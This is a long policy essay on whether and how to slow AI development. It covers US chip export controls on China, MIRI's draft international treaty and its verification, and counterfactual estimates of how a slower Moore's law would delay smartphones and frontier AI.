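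Faster chips are useful to a country whatever its rivals do, whereas in Grace's games a country gains from building only if it beats its rival. When Gwern proposed slowing Moore's law in 2012, some readers thought this difference undermined his comparison with nuclear weapons. They argued that the Non-Proliferation Treaty placed no controls on the five countries that already had the bomb, and gave them a cartel that they had the military power to enforce. But a limit on chips would hurt every country that signed, including those that only wanted to buy better computers. These readers thought it was more like cutting carbon emissions, where each country bears the burden of its own cuts and shares the benefit with everyone else.

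Gwern replied that chips are small and easy to trade, so a country that builds a fab passes most of the benefit on to its customers and has less reason to cheat than a country that wants a bomb. He also suggested that China would need decades to catch up if other countries cut it off from their suppliers.

The readers were right about motives, and Gwern's point about customers looks weaker now that TSMC keeps about half of its sales as operating profit. But the carbon comparison makes the problem look too hard in one respect, because any country can burn coal, while nobody can economically make the best chips without machines from a few other countries. Half a dozen governments could therefore restrict the rest. The comparison also makes the problem look too easy, because a country that cuts emissions alone loses some money, while one that lets a rival's computers pull far ahead may also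 lose a war.

### Technologies that people have held back

Grace thinks people imagine races where none exist and overestimate how strongly profit drives technology. She lists about ten valuable technologies that people have slowed for safety or ethical reasons, though some are much better evidence than others.

One is a vaccine against strep A, a bacterium that Grace says kills 500,000 people a year. The American drug regulator banned human trials of such vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s. No treaty stopped other countries from developing one, but none brought one to market. One influential regulator can apparently slow a whole field. But most of the deaths are in poor countries, so drug companies gave up little profit by not developing a vaccine.

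Human cloning and gene editing are a stronger case, because rival countries adopted similar limits without negotiating them. A Chinese court imprisoned a scientist in China who had edited the genes of embryos that became babies. But countries gave up little by accepting these limits. A country that edited its embryos would wait about twenty years for any advantage and might not get one, while a company that buys more AI chips can sell more computing within months.

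Grace also mentions recombinant DNA, the splicing of genes from one organism into another. Biologists suspended some of these experiments in 1974 and agreed on rules for resuming them the next year, at a conference in Asilomar, California. The pause was short, and regulators relaxed the rules within a few years when the accidents they feared didn't happen. Meanwhile the Soviet Union was secretly using genetic engineering in an enormous biological weapons programme. This breached a treaty it had signed in 1972, which had no provision for inspections.

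The Soviet programme is the closest of these cases to AI, because the technology had military value and nobody could check what the other side was doing. Grace's examples refute the idea that people always build whatever is profitable, but they are much weaker evidence on whether a government would give up something it thought a rival was using against it.

### American controls on chips for China

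Since 2022 the United States has tried to keep the best AI chips, and the machines for making them, out of China. This is the largest deliberate attempt to hold back a country's computing, and China never agreed to it.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 2019 | The Dutch government, under American pressure, stops ASML from sending EUV machines to China |
| October 2022 | The United States requires licences for leading AI chips and many chipmaking machines |
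| October 2023 | It extends the rules to weaker chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with them |
| December 2024 | It adds high-bandwidth memory and more machines |
| 2025 | It blocks a still weaker Nvidia chip, allows it again, and in December says it will also allow the stronger H200 |
| November 2026 | It restricts Chinese companies' use of American chips in other countries |

The latest US export rule took effect on 19 November. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres that provide "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China. They also need one for most sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where the US government thinks chips are likely to be diverted. A further change makes it harder for Chinese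 designers to have advanced chips made at foreign fabs.

The policy has been unsteady and hard to enforce. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026) describes the case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying American computing power to Chinese customers. The Commerce Department reportedly delayed for months and put Megaspeed on its list of restricted companies only after the affair became a public scandal.

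### What the controls did to computing capacity

Chinese companies, led by Huawei, have responded by making their own chips. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) of Epoch AI estimated the capacity of one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. They used satellite images to count and measure the cooling units on and around the buildings, and from those estimated that the computers could draw about 286 megawatts across four buildings, three of which appeared to be running. They used Huawei's sales figures to infer which chips were probably inside.

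They concluded that Horinger had about as much computing power as 81,000 Nvidia H100s (90% interval: 36,000 to 141,000). Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world, has about 14 times as much. By the end of March 2026, Huawei had sold 907,000 units of its main AI chip, the Ascend 910C, each about three quarters as powerful as an H100. On these figures, Colossus 2 has over 60% more computing power than all of those chips combined.

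Huawei makes fewer chips than Nvidia, and each is less powerful. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei therefore produces roughly 25 times less computing power. Memory is one of Huawei's worst shortages. A longer Epoch AI report on Huawei estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory in 2026, falling to 11 times in 2028 as Chinese production grows. But by then Nvidia should get nine times as much computing power as Huawei from each gigabyte, up from nearly three times. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic memory supply in 2028, it would produce only about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia.

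Chinese companies have also kept using American chips, some smuggled and many rented abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian report of a *South China Morning Post* story, puts the rented computing at the equivalent of a million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. A million H100s is about twelve times the computing at Horinger. Legal sales could add even more. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China’s AI Chip Deficit*, selling China three million H200s in 2026 would give it more AI computing power than its own industry could produce until at least 2028 or 2029.

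How far the controls hold back China's computing therefore depends heavily on American decisions about renting, licensing and smuggling. Rhodium Group estimated how many times more computing the United States would have than Chinese companies under two policies. The looser policy lets Chinese companies rent American chips through large American cloud providers. Under the stricter one, the United States enforces its limits on renting and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences.

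| Policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 if Chinese chipmaking grows slowly | Gap in 2030 if it grows fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | 7× | 5× | 3× |
| Stricter | 12× | 17× | 5× |

Strict controls would make a large difference in 2030 if Chinese fabs struggle, and a small one if they do well. Rhodium Group thinks the most likely outcome is a muddled policy between strict and looser controls. Gwern guesses that China would need decades if it had no foreign suppliers, but this is untested because China has never been fully cut off. Chinese companies bought a lot of chipmaking equipment before the rules tightened, and they have kept finding ways to use foreign chips.

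### What the controls did to AI capability

The United States leads China by much less in AI capability than in computing. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (November 2026), Dan Wang of the Hoover Institution writes that the United States has roughly seven times China's computing capacity, but that its leading labs are only six to nine months ahead. The MIRI researchers estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months.

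A large difference in computing can go with a short delay because the frontier moves so fast. On the lower estimate of algorithmic progress, effective compute grows about 15.6-fold a year. A lab with a seventh of the computing, equally good algorithms and the same rate of growth would reach each level of capability late by

$$\frac{\log 7}{\log 15.6} \approx 0.71 \text{ years},$$

or eight and a half months. On the higher estimate, 52-fold a year, the delay is about six months. The close match with Wang's six to nine months is partly luck, since no lab uses a whole country's chips. But the calculation gives a sense of what tighter controls could do. Increasing the gap from sevenfold to twelvefold would add only about two months to the delay.

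Chinese developers have also worked around the shortage. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes their interest in other kinds of progress partly to such constraints. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* describes the spread of open models that need less computing. Chinese chips have begun to run popular models and train some. Another method is distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a better one, which may well be American.

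None of this shows that the controls failed, because Chinese labs might have caught up or moved ahead without them. The controls also limit how much AI a country can run, which may come to matter more than who has the best model. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) estimates that the United States has nine times as much computing power as China. With equally good models, it could run about nine times as many AI workers. Parrack expects a smaller advantage in research, because doubling the number of experiments doesn't double the rate of discovery. A leading American lab with 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese one might do research 1.9 times as fast.

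Parrack concludes that the United States could safely slow its frontier research even if China didn't, as long as it kept its advantage in chips. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) adds that slowing American labs would also slow Chinese ones, because they would have weaker American models to learn from. If so, the leader in the payoff table risks less by slowing first. How much less depends on how far Chinese labs rely on copying. If they rely mostly on their own research, they could still catch up in the six to nine months that Wang estimates.

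The controls may also have made a joint slowdown harder to negotiate. Rhodium Group describes the Chinese government as trying to do without American chips so that it can't be cut off. Tao (2026), in the state-run *Global Times* article *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, quotes the view that tighter rules could constrain China's computing but also speed its move to domestic chips. Each new Chinese fab weakens other countries' control over chipmaking. After four years of American efforts to hold back Chinese computing, Chinese officials also have good reason to suspect that a proposed joint slowdown is another such effort.

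### MIRI's draft agreement

Any agreement would have to overcome that suspicion. MIRI's draft starts with the United States and China as the only members of a governing council, which could later admit others. The council would act by consensus, and each member could veto the decisions of a separate technical body. The vetoes might make the deal acceptable to both governments, but they also mean the council could hardly act against either. Each country's intelligence services, and the threat that it would start racing again, would deter the other from cheating.

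The main limits concern training and chips:

- Nobody may train a model with more than $10^{24}$ operations, or use more than $10^{23}$ to train an existing model further. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about $4 \times 10^{24}$.
- Training runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ operations need approval and monitoring. Smaller ones don't.
- Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, has to be in a monitored facility.
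- Members track all new AI chips, and deny chips and chipmaking equipment to countries that stay outside.

People could go on using existing AI models, and the draft leaves room for specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

The limit of 16 chips is meant to make secret training too slow. An H100 can do about $10^{15}$ operations a second, and training typically achieves around half of that at best. A hidden cluster of 16 would take about four years to reach $10^{24}$ operations. It would reach $10^{22}$ in two weeks, so the lower threshold would be easy to break unnoticed.

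Better algorithms would undermine both limits. If efficiency tripled every year, after three years the hidden cluster could train the equivalent of today's $10^{24}$-operation model in under two months. To prevent that, inspectors would have to lower the limit from 16 chips to less than one. The draft therefore also restricts research, though its authors dislike doing so.

Members would first have to find the chips that already exist. The draft relies on sales records, mandatory reporting, electricity use, whistleblowers, inspections and spying. Inspectors would then need continuing physical access to the data centres to check whether chips were training new models or only running old ones. Tamper-resistant devices on the chips might eventually replace much of this, but they aren't ready.

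AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes a cruder alternative. Each country would place inspectors inside the other's leading AI labs, where they could question staff and read code, messages and records of what the chips were doing. Labs already keep most of these records. Chip sales, satellite images and electricity use would help reveal any labs a government was hiding. As a precedent, the article cites the American and Russian inspectors who counted warheads at each other's bases for more than two decades.

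But inspecting a lab gives away more than counting warheads does, because an inspector who reads the lab's code learns exactly how its models work. AI Frontiers replies that both countries can already steal most of these secrets. That may be true, but a government would find it far harder to let inspectors see its secrets than to put up with theft. The inspections also work best for known labs and would do less to catch a small group using a few dozen chips in a warehouse.

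Under the MIRI draft, members would first use diplomacy, sanctions and visa bans to enforce the agreement. If those failed, members could disrupt a dangerous project after going through a process for settling disputes. In *The Closing Window*, MIRI's Barnett accepts more explicitly that the most extreme cases might require military force. A threat of force would be far more credible against a small country than against China or the United States, which both have nuclear weapons.

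The draft borrows much of its form from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has 191 members. India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without joining it, and North Korea left and built them. Most people would still call that treaty a success, because a world with nine nuclear powers is better than one with thirty. The MIRI researchers believe a single superintelligence in the wrong conditions could kill everyone. By that standard, an AI treaty with the same record would have failed four times. It might still delay disaster by years, which would be valuable if people used the time well.

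### How the option could disappear

In *The Closing Window* (August 2026), Barnett argues that governments may lose the ability to restrain AI before they decide to use it. He lists 15 developments that could remove that ability and judges how hard each would be to reverse. The four that look reversible are mainly political, such as governments refusing inspections or AI companies lobbying against limits, and leaders can change their minds about those. Many of the technical developments look almost impossible to reverse.

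The spread of chips is one of Barnett's main concerns. Most AI computing power is still in a fairly small number of large data centres, so it is easy to find. But the number of chips in smaller countries is growing, and smuggled chips leave no reliable records. The danger depends on the total number of chips that inspectors can't find, so a missing 1% becomes more dangerous as the world's stock grows.

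Distributed training could make small clusters dangerous too. Developers usually train a large model on chips in one place because the chips have to exchange data constantly. Researchers are finding ways to train over ordinary internet links by exchanging data less often. Under the MIRI draft, a hundred separate clusters of 16 H100s would all be legal without monitoring. If somebody could link them without losing speed, the clusters would reach $10^{24}$ operations in about two weeks, using around $50 million worth of chips. The draft counts clusters that work together as one, but an inspector would first have to discover the link. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, though a skilled group might disguise it.

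A dangerous model would be even harder to contain once it existed. Training it may take tens of thousands of chips, but running it takes only a few. The best downloadable models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a cheap disk. A company can delete its copies, but nobody knows how to prove to another government that none are left.

Barnett therefore recommends measures that cost little now: tracking chips, building devices that report their location, renting computing to small customers instead of selling them chips, and exchanging information with China. Barnett acknowledges that nobody can say when it will be too late, and gives this as a reason to act early. This is a reasonable argument for cheap measures but a weaker one for expensive measures, because it may not be too late for many years, or it may be too late already.

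### Who would control the world's chips

Some people who accept that AI is dangerous think a strict slowdown could be worse. *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*, an essay by an adviser to the American government on chip export controls, argues that whoever controlled the world's supply of computing would hold enormous power. A leader who wanted to stay in office could use that power to monitor opponents or cut off their computers. The result might be a permanent dictatorship, which the essay suggests could be worse than extinction.

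Supporters of control often compare AI chips to uranium, but the essay rejects the comparison. Large amounts of uranium have two main uses, bombs and electricity, and inspectors can monitor the uranium without monitoring the people who use the electricity. AI chips have countless uses. The essay's author spent months looking for a way to detect only the dangerous ones while preserving everyone else's privacy, and concluded that there probably wasn't one. The essay does support milder measures, including some export controls and rules requiring sellers to know who their customers are.

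The MIRI researchers answer that the present course is more likely than a treaty to end in tyranny. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. A treaty would at least divide authority between governments, and the researchers suggest limiting abuse through narrow legal powers and public reporting. They also point out that governments already inspect nuclear plants and restrict exports without becoming dictatorships.

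This answer works only if the treaty prevents superintelligence. If the treaty delayed it by ten years and then collapsed, the world could face both superintelligence and governments that had spent the decade learning to control computing. Dividing authority between Washington and Beijing would also give people in other countries little protection, because the two governments might watch each other closely but agree on how to treat everyone else.

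The danger depends heavily on what inspectors need to see. Checking whether a data centre is training a large model doesn't require reading what people ask their chatbots. But if somebody had already built a model that could help make biological weapons or design its own successor, inspectors would have to check how people used it. They might also have to look for it on small private clusters. People who worry about government power therefore have a reason to prefer limits on training while those can still work, because the checks needed later would be much more intrusive.

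The objection is weakest against policies that slow chip improvement, because a government could end research subsidies or tax new chips without knowing who owned a computer or what it was doing. Such policies would also do the least to slow frontier AI, and everyone who uses a computer would bear the cost.

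## When smartphones and modern AI would have arrived under a slower Moore's law

Slower chip improvement would set back everyone who uses a computer. We can estimate the delay by replaying the real history of chips at a slower pace and seeing when familiar products become possible.

### Replaying the record

Suppose chips really reached some level in year $t$. In the slower history, their doubling time lengthens from $d$ to $d'$ in an earlier year $s$. Everything up to year $s$ happens on schedule, and everything afterwards takes $d'/d$ times as long. The level therefore arrives in year

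$$t' = s + (t-s)\,\frac{d'}{d}$$

Intel sold its first microprocessor in 1971 and Apple released the iPhone in 2007, 36 years later. At two years per doubling, that is 18 doublings. At three years per doubling, those 18 doublings would have taken 54 years, so the chips of 2007 would have arrived in 2025.

| Slowing starts in | New doubling time (instead of 2 years) | Chips of 2007 arrive in | Chips of 2020 arrive in | Shortfall in transistors per chip in 2020 |
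|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 3 years | 2025 | 2044 | 290-fold |
| 1971 | 4 years | 2043 | 2069 | 4,900-fold |
| 1990 | 3 years | 2015 | 2035 | 32-fold |
| 1990 | 4 years | 2024 | 2050 | 180-fold |
| 2000 | 3 years | 2010 | 2030 | 10-fold |
| 2000 | 4 years | 2014 | 2040 | 32-fold |

The starting date matters so much because the delay keeps growing. With a three-year doubling time, each year between the start and a chip's actual release date adds six months to its delay. Starting in 1971 instead of 1990 would delay every chip released after 1990 by a further nine and a half years, which means chips in any given year after 1990 would have a ninth as many transistors. People in 1971 would also not have known what they were delaying.

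For the fiftieth anniversary of Moore's law, the research firm IHS also calculated that a three-year doubling time would have left the world of 2015 with the technology of 1998, according to Semiconductor Digest's *IHS says Moore's Law led to trillions of dollars*. The formula gives the same answer if the slowing starts in 1965. IHS added that smartphones would still have been nine years away, but nine years is the actual gap between 1998 and 2007. At the slower pace, that progress would have taken thirteen and a half years, so smartphones would have arrived in about 2028.

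Transistor counts never doubled at a steady two-year pace. Tuomi found that on Intel's processors they doubled about every 22 months in the 1970s, later about every 33 months, and every 54 months within the Pentium families. The formula still works for an uneven record because it depends only on the ratio $d'/d$. A "three-year doubling time" then means that every real interval becomes 50% longer.

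A slowdown of this size could happen without regulation. Flamm dates the industry's switch from a three-year to a two-year cycle to the mid-1990s. If the industry had stayed on the three-year cycle, the chips of 2007 would have arrived around 2013.

### Taking a phone apart

These dates are for chips, but a smartphone has many other parts. Electronics360's *Apple iPhone Teardown* (2012) lists the 2007 costs of the first iPhone's parts. The materials for the 8-gigabyte model, which sold for $599, cost about $218.

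| Part | Cost in 2007 | How far it depended on Moore's law |
|---|---|---|
| Flash storage | $48 | Almost entirely |
| Main processor and working memory | $28 | Almost entirely |
| Cellular, Wi-Fi and Bluetooth chips | $22 | Heavily, though older chips were good enough |
| Touchscreen and display | $52 | Little |
| Camera | $9 | Partly, because the image sensor is a chip |
| Battery | $4 | Only because efficient chips let a small one last |
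| Mobile network | Outside the phone | Partly, through the electronics in masts and servers |

Storage, processing and communication chips made up a little under half the cost of the first iPhone. If transistor counts had doubled every three years from 1971, chips in 2007 would have had one sixty-fourth as many transistors. If memory had followed the same path, the same money would have bought 128 megabytes of storage and 2 megabytes of working memory, about as much working memory as a Palm pocket organiser had in 1998. Apple's software, a stripped-down version of its desktop operating system, would have been far too big.

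The radio needed less advanced chips. The first iPhone used a two-year-old set of them and a slow type of mobile data connection, although a faster one was already spreading. Electronic Design's *Component Suppliers for the iPhone 3G Based on Physical Teardown* shows that even the next model, the 2008 iPhone 3G, had a radio transceiver made with 130-nanometre technology, which dates from about 2002. In the slower history that transceiver arrives in 2017, well before the processor and the storage. Decoding the signal takes more computing, and the iPhone 3G had a separate chip with two processors for it.

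Batteries improve through chemistry, so slower chipmaking needn't have slowed their progress. But a phone also needs chips that use little power. Fortune's *Moore's Law turns 50 but will it soon cease to exist* (2015) estimates that computing had become about 10,000 times more energy-efficient since 1980. Without that gain, a battery that can power a phone's chips for a day would power them for about nine seconds.

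MIT Technology Review's *Apple's iPhone* (2007) describes the multitouch screen as the one big exception in a phone built mostly from tried-and-true components. A touchscreen uses a grid of transparent conductors on glass, with features far larger than a transistor on a chip. Under a slower Moore's law, it could have arrived roughly on time, but years before a processor fast enough to make good use of it.

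Designers would probably not have waited until 2025, though. If they had accepted a quarter of the iPhone's memory and processing power, they would have needed two fewer doublings and could have started selling phones in 2019. Paying four times as much for the chips, or about $300 more per phone, would have had the same effect. IBM sold a touchscreen phone with email and a calendar in 1994, so smartphones did not become possible all at once. In this slower history, a recognisable smartphone would probably have appeared in the late 2010s, but with less memory or a higher price than the iPhone.

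### Buying AI early

AI developers can make up for worse chips much more easily than phone designers can, because a data centre has room for more chips. C++Now's *MatMul Part1* (2025) lists the hardware behind two landmarks. In 2012 researchers trained AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep-learning boom, on two video-game graphics cards. In 2020 OpenAI trained the language model GPT-3 on 10,000 Nvidia V100 chips. The hardware's peak speed rose about 400,000-fold, with a factor of 5,000 from using more chips and a factor of 79 from using better ones. On a logarithmic scale, using more chips accounted for about two thirds of the growth.

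If transistor counts had doubled every three years from 1971, chips in 2012 would have had about 1/114 as many transistors as they did. If their speed had fallen in proportion, training AlexNet would have taken around 230 graphics cards instead of two. At $500 each, they would have cost about $115,000. A university could have paid that, but two graduate students and their supervisor would have had trouble getting the money for a method most of their field had given up on. The cards might not even have existed yet, because chipmakers developed them for 3D games, which would also have come later.

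Training GPT-3 took about $3 \times 10^{23}$ operations. If the V100s ran at a third of their peak speed, that was about two million chip-hours, or $4 million at an assumed price of $2 an hour. In the slower history, the same training run in 2020 would have cost about $1.1 billion. The cost would then have halved every three years, reaching $130 million around 2029 and $4 million in 2044. A developer willing to spend 32 times as much as OpenAI could have trained GPT-3 fifteen years before the date in the table.

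Companies might not have paid to train large AI models under a slower Moore's law. They spend so much now because cheaper models worked, and there would have been fewer of those successes to persuade them. There would also have been much less online text to train on, because computing in 2020 would have been at the level it actually reached in about 2003.

Better algorithms could also have helped. If algorithmic efficiency had tripled every year, as in the lower estimate, it would have made up for a 290-fold shortfall in a little over five years. But researchers would have had worse computers for their experiments, and some of the best ideas show their full value only in large models. Allowing for all this, a model like GPT-3 would more likely have appeared in the 2030s than in 2020 or 2044, and only a rich company or a government could have built it.

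### Leaner software and specialised chips

Engineers would also have made more careful use of the chips they had. Early programmers had to plan their programs around the machine, and many programs wouldn't fit without intense work on performance (MIT course slides, 2024). The Apple II of 1977 had 48 kilobytes of memory. As computers improved, it became cheaper to buy a faster one than to pay programmers to make programs smaller and faster.

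FastCode's *Optimizing Matrix Multiplication Using OpenCilk* (2024) shows how much slower ordinary code can run than the hardware allows. Its first version of a program that multiplies two large matrices takes nearly six hours, while the ninth takes 0.39 seconds on the same machine, about 53,000 times as fast. Switching to the C language, reordering the loops and changing the compiler's settings made the program 385 times as fast. The rest of the gain came mostly from using many processor cores at once and from special instructions that older chips lacked.

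A 385-fold gain equals more than eight doublings, or about 26 years of progress at the three-year pace. Few programs could be sped up that much, though, because matrix multiplication is unusually simple and regular. It is also the main operation in training neural networks, and AI developers already use highly tuned versions of it. Leaner software would therefore have helped phones and office computers more than AI.

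The other response is to design chips for one kind of work. *Trends in Processor Architecture* (2018) gives the usual objection that a specialised chip has fewer uses over which to spread its cost. It also has to compete with ordinary processors that keep improving. If a specialised chip starts out ten times as fast, ordinary processors catch up in less than seven years if their speed doubles every two years, but in ten years if it doubles every three. Slower progress therefore gives the designer longer to earn back the cost of the chip.

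When ordinary processors improve more slowly, a specialised chip can be worth designing even if its speed advantage is much smaller. *Specialized processors are seemingly overtaking general purpose chips*, a forum post, quotes a calculation for a product with a market of about 83,000 processors. In 2000–04, a specialised chip had to be 100 times as fast as an ordinary processor to be worth designing. By 2008–13, when ordinary processors were improving more slowly, twice as fast was enough.

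Researchers disagree about how far specialised design can replace smaller transistors. Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, gives the most optimistic figures in *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (2024). He reports that a single Nvidia chip's speed at running AI models rose 5,000-fold in 12 years. He attributes a factor of only about 3 to better manufacturing, against 16 to 32 for shorter number formats and 12.5 for instructions that do more arithmetic at once. Fuchs and Wentzlaff (2019), in *The Accelerator Wall*, found nearly the opposite for chips that mine Bitcoin. Speed per unit of chip area rose 510-fold, with better transistors contributing a factor of 307 and better design only 1.7. Graphics chips drew games four to six times as fast in 2017 as in 2011, and design contributed a factor of at most 1.44.

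Part of the disagreement is over how much of the gain to credit to manufacturing. Nvidia's newest chip in Dally's comparison has about 29 times as many transistors as the oldest, and the new instructions need many of them, so a factor of 3 for manufacturing looks too low. The two cases also differ in how much room designers had to improve. Dally's period covers the years when Nvidia first adapted its chips to neural networks, a large gain that designers can make only once. In a slower history, they would have had reason to make it at an earlier stage of chip technology, and would then have had to wait for better transistors.

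*Defying Moore*, a study of chip economics, gives another reason to think that transistor counts exaggerate the delay to AI. In its model, moving from 12-nanometre to 3-nanometre technology speeds up language models by at most 2.9 times, rather than the eight times expected from a traditional reading of Moore's law, because the processor spends much of its time waiting for data from memory. The study also finds that a specialised 12-nanometre design could beat Nvidia's 7- and 5-nanometre chips. But the model assumes that an older processor can have equally fast memory. Memory is also made in fabs, so a general slowdown in chipmaking would hold back memory as well as processors.

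### What happened after 2004

Growth in single-processor speed has already slowed, which provides a test. According to Soft Machines, this speed rose by more than 50% a year until heat became the limit around 2004, so it doubled about every 1.7 years. *KHARMA* (2024), which describes software for simulating black holes, puts the growth since 2008 at $2^{0.12t}$, with $t$ in years, or one doubling every 8.3 years.

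If the slowdown began in 2008, the formula implies that the processor speeds once expected in 2014 won't arrive until 2037. That may well be right for single processors. But smartphones spread and deep learning took off during this period because the industry found other ways to use its transistors. It put several processors on each chip and moved the hardest work from phones to data centres, as Apple did with its voice assistant Siri. Programmers moved whatever they could divide into parallel tasks onto graphics chips, whose speed grew about 320-fold from 2006 to 2023, or as $2^{0.49t}$ with $t$ in years.

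A forecaster who had dated products by processor speed would have been badly wrong, which is a good reason to distrust the exact dates in the table above. But the industry could respond as it did only because transistors kept getting smaller. A government that slowed chipmaking itself would also slow multi-core processors, graphics chips and memory, leaving engineers fewer ways to compensate.

### A slowdown starting in 2027

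The right starting point for a slowdown that begins in 2027 is the current rate of improvement in AI chips. Their price-performance has recently doubled every 1.7 years, by Epoch AI's estimate, compared with about every 2.5 years over the longer run. The longer-run figure may be the better guide to 2035, because the recent one covers only three years, and most of the growth in that period came from a single new generation of chips.

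| Doubling time from 2027 | Gain by 2035 if it would have been 1.7 years | Gain by 2035 if it would have been 2.5 years | Chips of 2035 match those expected in | Chips expected in 2035 arrive in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 26-fold | 9-fold | 2035 | 2035 |
| Half as long again | 9-fold | 4-fold | 2032 | 2039 |
| Twice as long | 5-fold | 3-fold | 2031 | 2043 |

Even the harsher slowdown leaves chips only four years behind by 2035, because it has had just eight years to take effect. AI developers could make up the difference by buying three to five times as many chips, if they could find the money and electricity. They already rely heavily on buying more chips. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Broadcom's shipments of Google's AI chips doubled in computing power between the second and third quarters of 2026, while the number of chips rose by about 65%. Most of the growth therefore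 came from more chips, even as buyers moved to a more powerful model.

Longer training runs are a less promising substitute. Epoch AI estimates that runs of more than about nine months aren't worthwhile, and that frontier developers will reach that length around 2027. If chips improved more slowly, slightly longer runs might be worthwhile, since a developer would lose less by starting early on older hardware.

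The effect on frontier AI depends mostly on whether algorithms would keep improving at the same rate. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that they wouldn't. In their model, researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, and only the computing used for experiments limits them. In the long run, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency is then proportional to that of experimental computing:

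$$g_{\text{algorithms}} = \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\, g_{\text{experiments}}$$

Here $\lambda$ measures how much extra computing speeds up research, and $\beta$ measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If computing grows half as fast, algorithmic efficiency also grows half as fast.

Whitfill and colleagues apply this to the time horizon, a measure from the AI testing group METR. It is the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a human, that an AI agent can complete with a given reliability. At 50% reliability, the time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, while computing also grew at a steady rate. From these two trends, they derive that the time horizon's growth rate should be proportional to that of computing. They tested part of the theory on two families of language models whose members differ in size but share the same algorithms. A single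 slope relating computing to time horizon explained 91% of the variation within the families, though the gains levelled off somewhat for the largest models.

The table below shows how far frontier AI would be set back by 2035, under both assumptions, if the doubling time of AI chips rose from 1.7 to 3.4 years in 2027.

| Growth in spending on computing per year | Algorithms still improve 3× a year | Algorithms slow in proportion to computing |
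|---|---|---|
| 3.5× | 7 months | 12 months |
| 1.7× | 10 months | 21 months |
| None | 13 months | 4 years |

Spending can't grow 3.5-fold every year to 2035, so the top row gives too short a delay. The middle row is closer to the industry's present overall growth. It implies that, without a slowdown, computing grows about 2.5-fold a year, and Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that capacity grew 2.6-fold in the year to November 2026. A delay of one to two years by 2035 therefore seems a reasonable central estimate, though the delay would be longer if investors lost interest.

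Whitfill and colleagues also estimated the delay if spending growth weakened without any policy. In the OpenAI projections they used, computing grows more slowly from about 2028. AI that can do month-long software tasks with 50% reliability then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and 80% reliability is delayed by seven years. More distant milestones are delayed longer because more of the wait falls after the slowdown begins.

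Their model leaves out the possibility that AI systems could speed up research without more computing. If they can, progress in algorithms would slow less than progress in computing, and the delays would be closer to those in the first column of the table, or even shorter.

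## What people would lose in smartphones and ordinary computing

If chips improved half as fast from 2027, phones and laptops would be about four years behind schedule by 2035. Existing devices would keep working, but people would wait longer for better and cheaper ones. Firms, weather services and hospitals would pay more for the same computing than they otherwise would. These losses are hard to measure because much of what people get from computers is free and so hardly shows up in economic statistics.

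### What GDP leaves out

GDP adds up what people spend on finished goods and services. Consumer surplus is the value they get beyond what they spend. Suppose three people would pay at most $800, $500 and $250 for a phone. At a price of $400, only two buy one. They spend $800, and their surplus is $400 plus $100, or $500. If cheaper chips bring the price down to $200, all three buy. They spend $600, a quarter less than before, but their surplus nearly doubles to $600 plus $300 plus $50, or $950.

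Statisticians partly correct for this by adjusting GDP for falling prices, so that it counts three phones instead of two. They can't do that for something with no price. When a free map app replaces a $150 satellite navigation unit, $150 of spending disappears from GDP even if the driver now has a better map. *Using massive online choice experiments to measure changes in well-being* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers, 2019) reports that the information sector made up about 4 to 5% of the American economy in 2016, the same as 35 years earlier. It also cites an estimate that producers keep only 2.2% of the gains from innovation. If that is roughly right, the profits of chip and phone companies are a poor guide to how much people would lose from a slowdown.

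### Paying people to go without

Economists can put a value on free goods by offering people money to give them up. In 2016 and 2017, Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked American Facebook users whether they would leave the site for a month in return for money. Each person considered a single offer of between $1 and $1,000. To give people a reason to answer honestly, the researchers carried out the choices of one respondent in 200, picked at random. They checked that those who had agreed to leave had stayed away before paying them. Half of respondents would have accepted about $48 in 2016 and $38 in 2017, a difference that could be due to chance.

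The same team also asked hypothetical questions about giving up whole categories of service for a year. This sample was much larger, with 64,940 responses over the two years. The last column of the table gives a rough date by which each service was popular.

| Service | Median sum wanted for a year without it, 2017 | Popular by about |
|---|---|---|
| Search engines | $17,530 | 2000 |
| Email | $8,414 | 2000 |
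| Maps | $3,648 | 2000 on computers, 2010 on phones |
| Video | $1,173 | 2010 |
| Online shopping | $842 | 2000 |
| Social media | $322 | 2010 |
| Music | $168 | 2010 |
| Instant messaging | $155 | 2000 |

Search and email make up 80% of the total, and people already used both on late-1990s computers. Today's search engines cover far more pages and run on far better machines, so some of their value is newer. But the amounts mostly measure the value of having computing at all. A slowdown starting in 2027 would take away only the next improvements, which may be worth much less.

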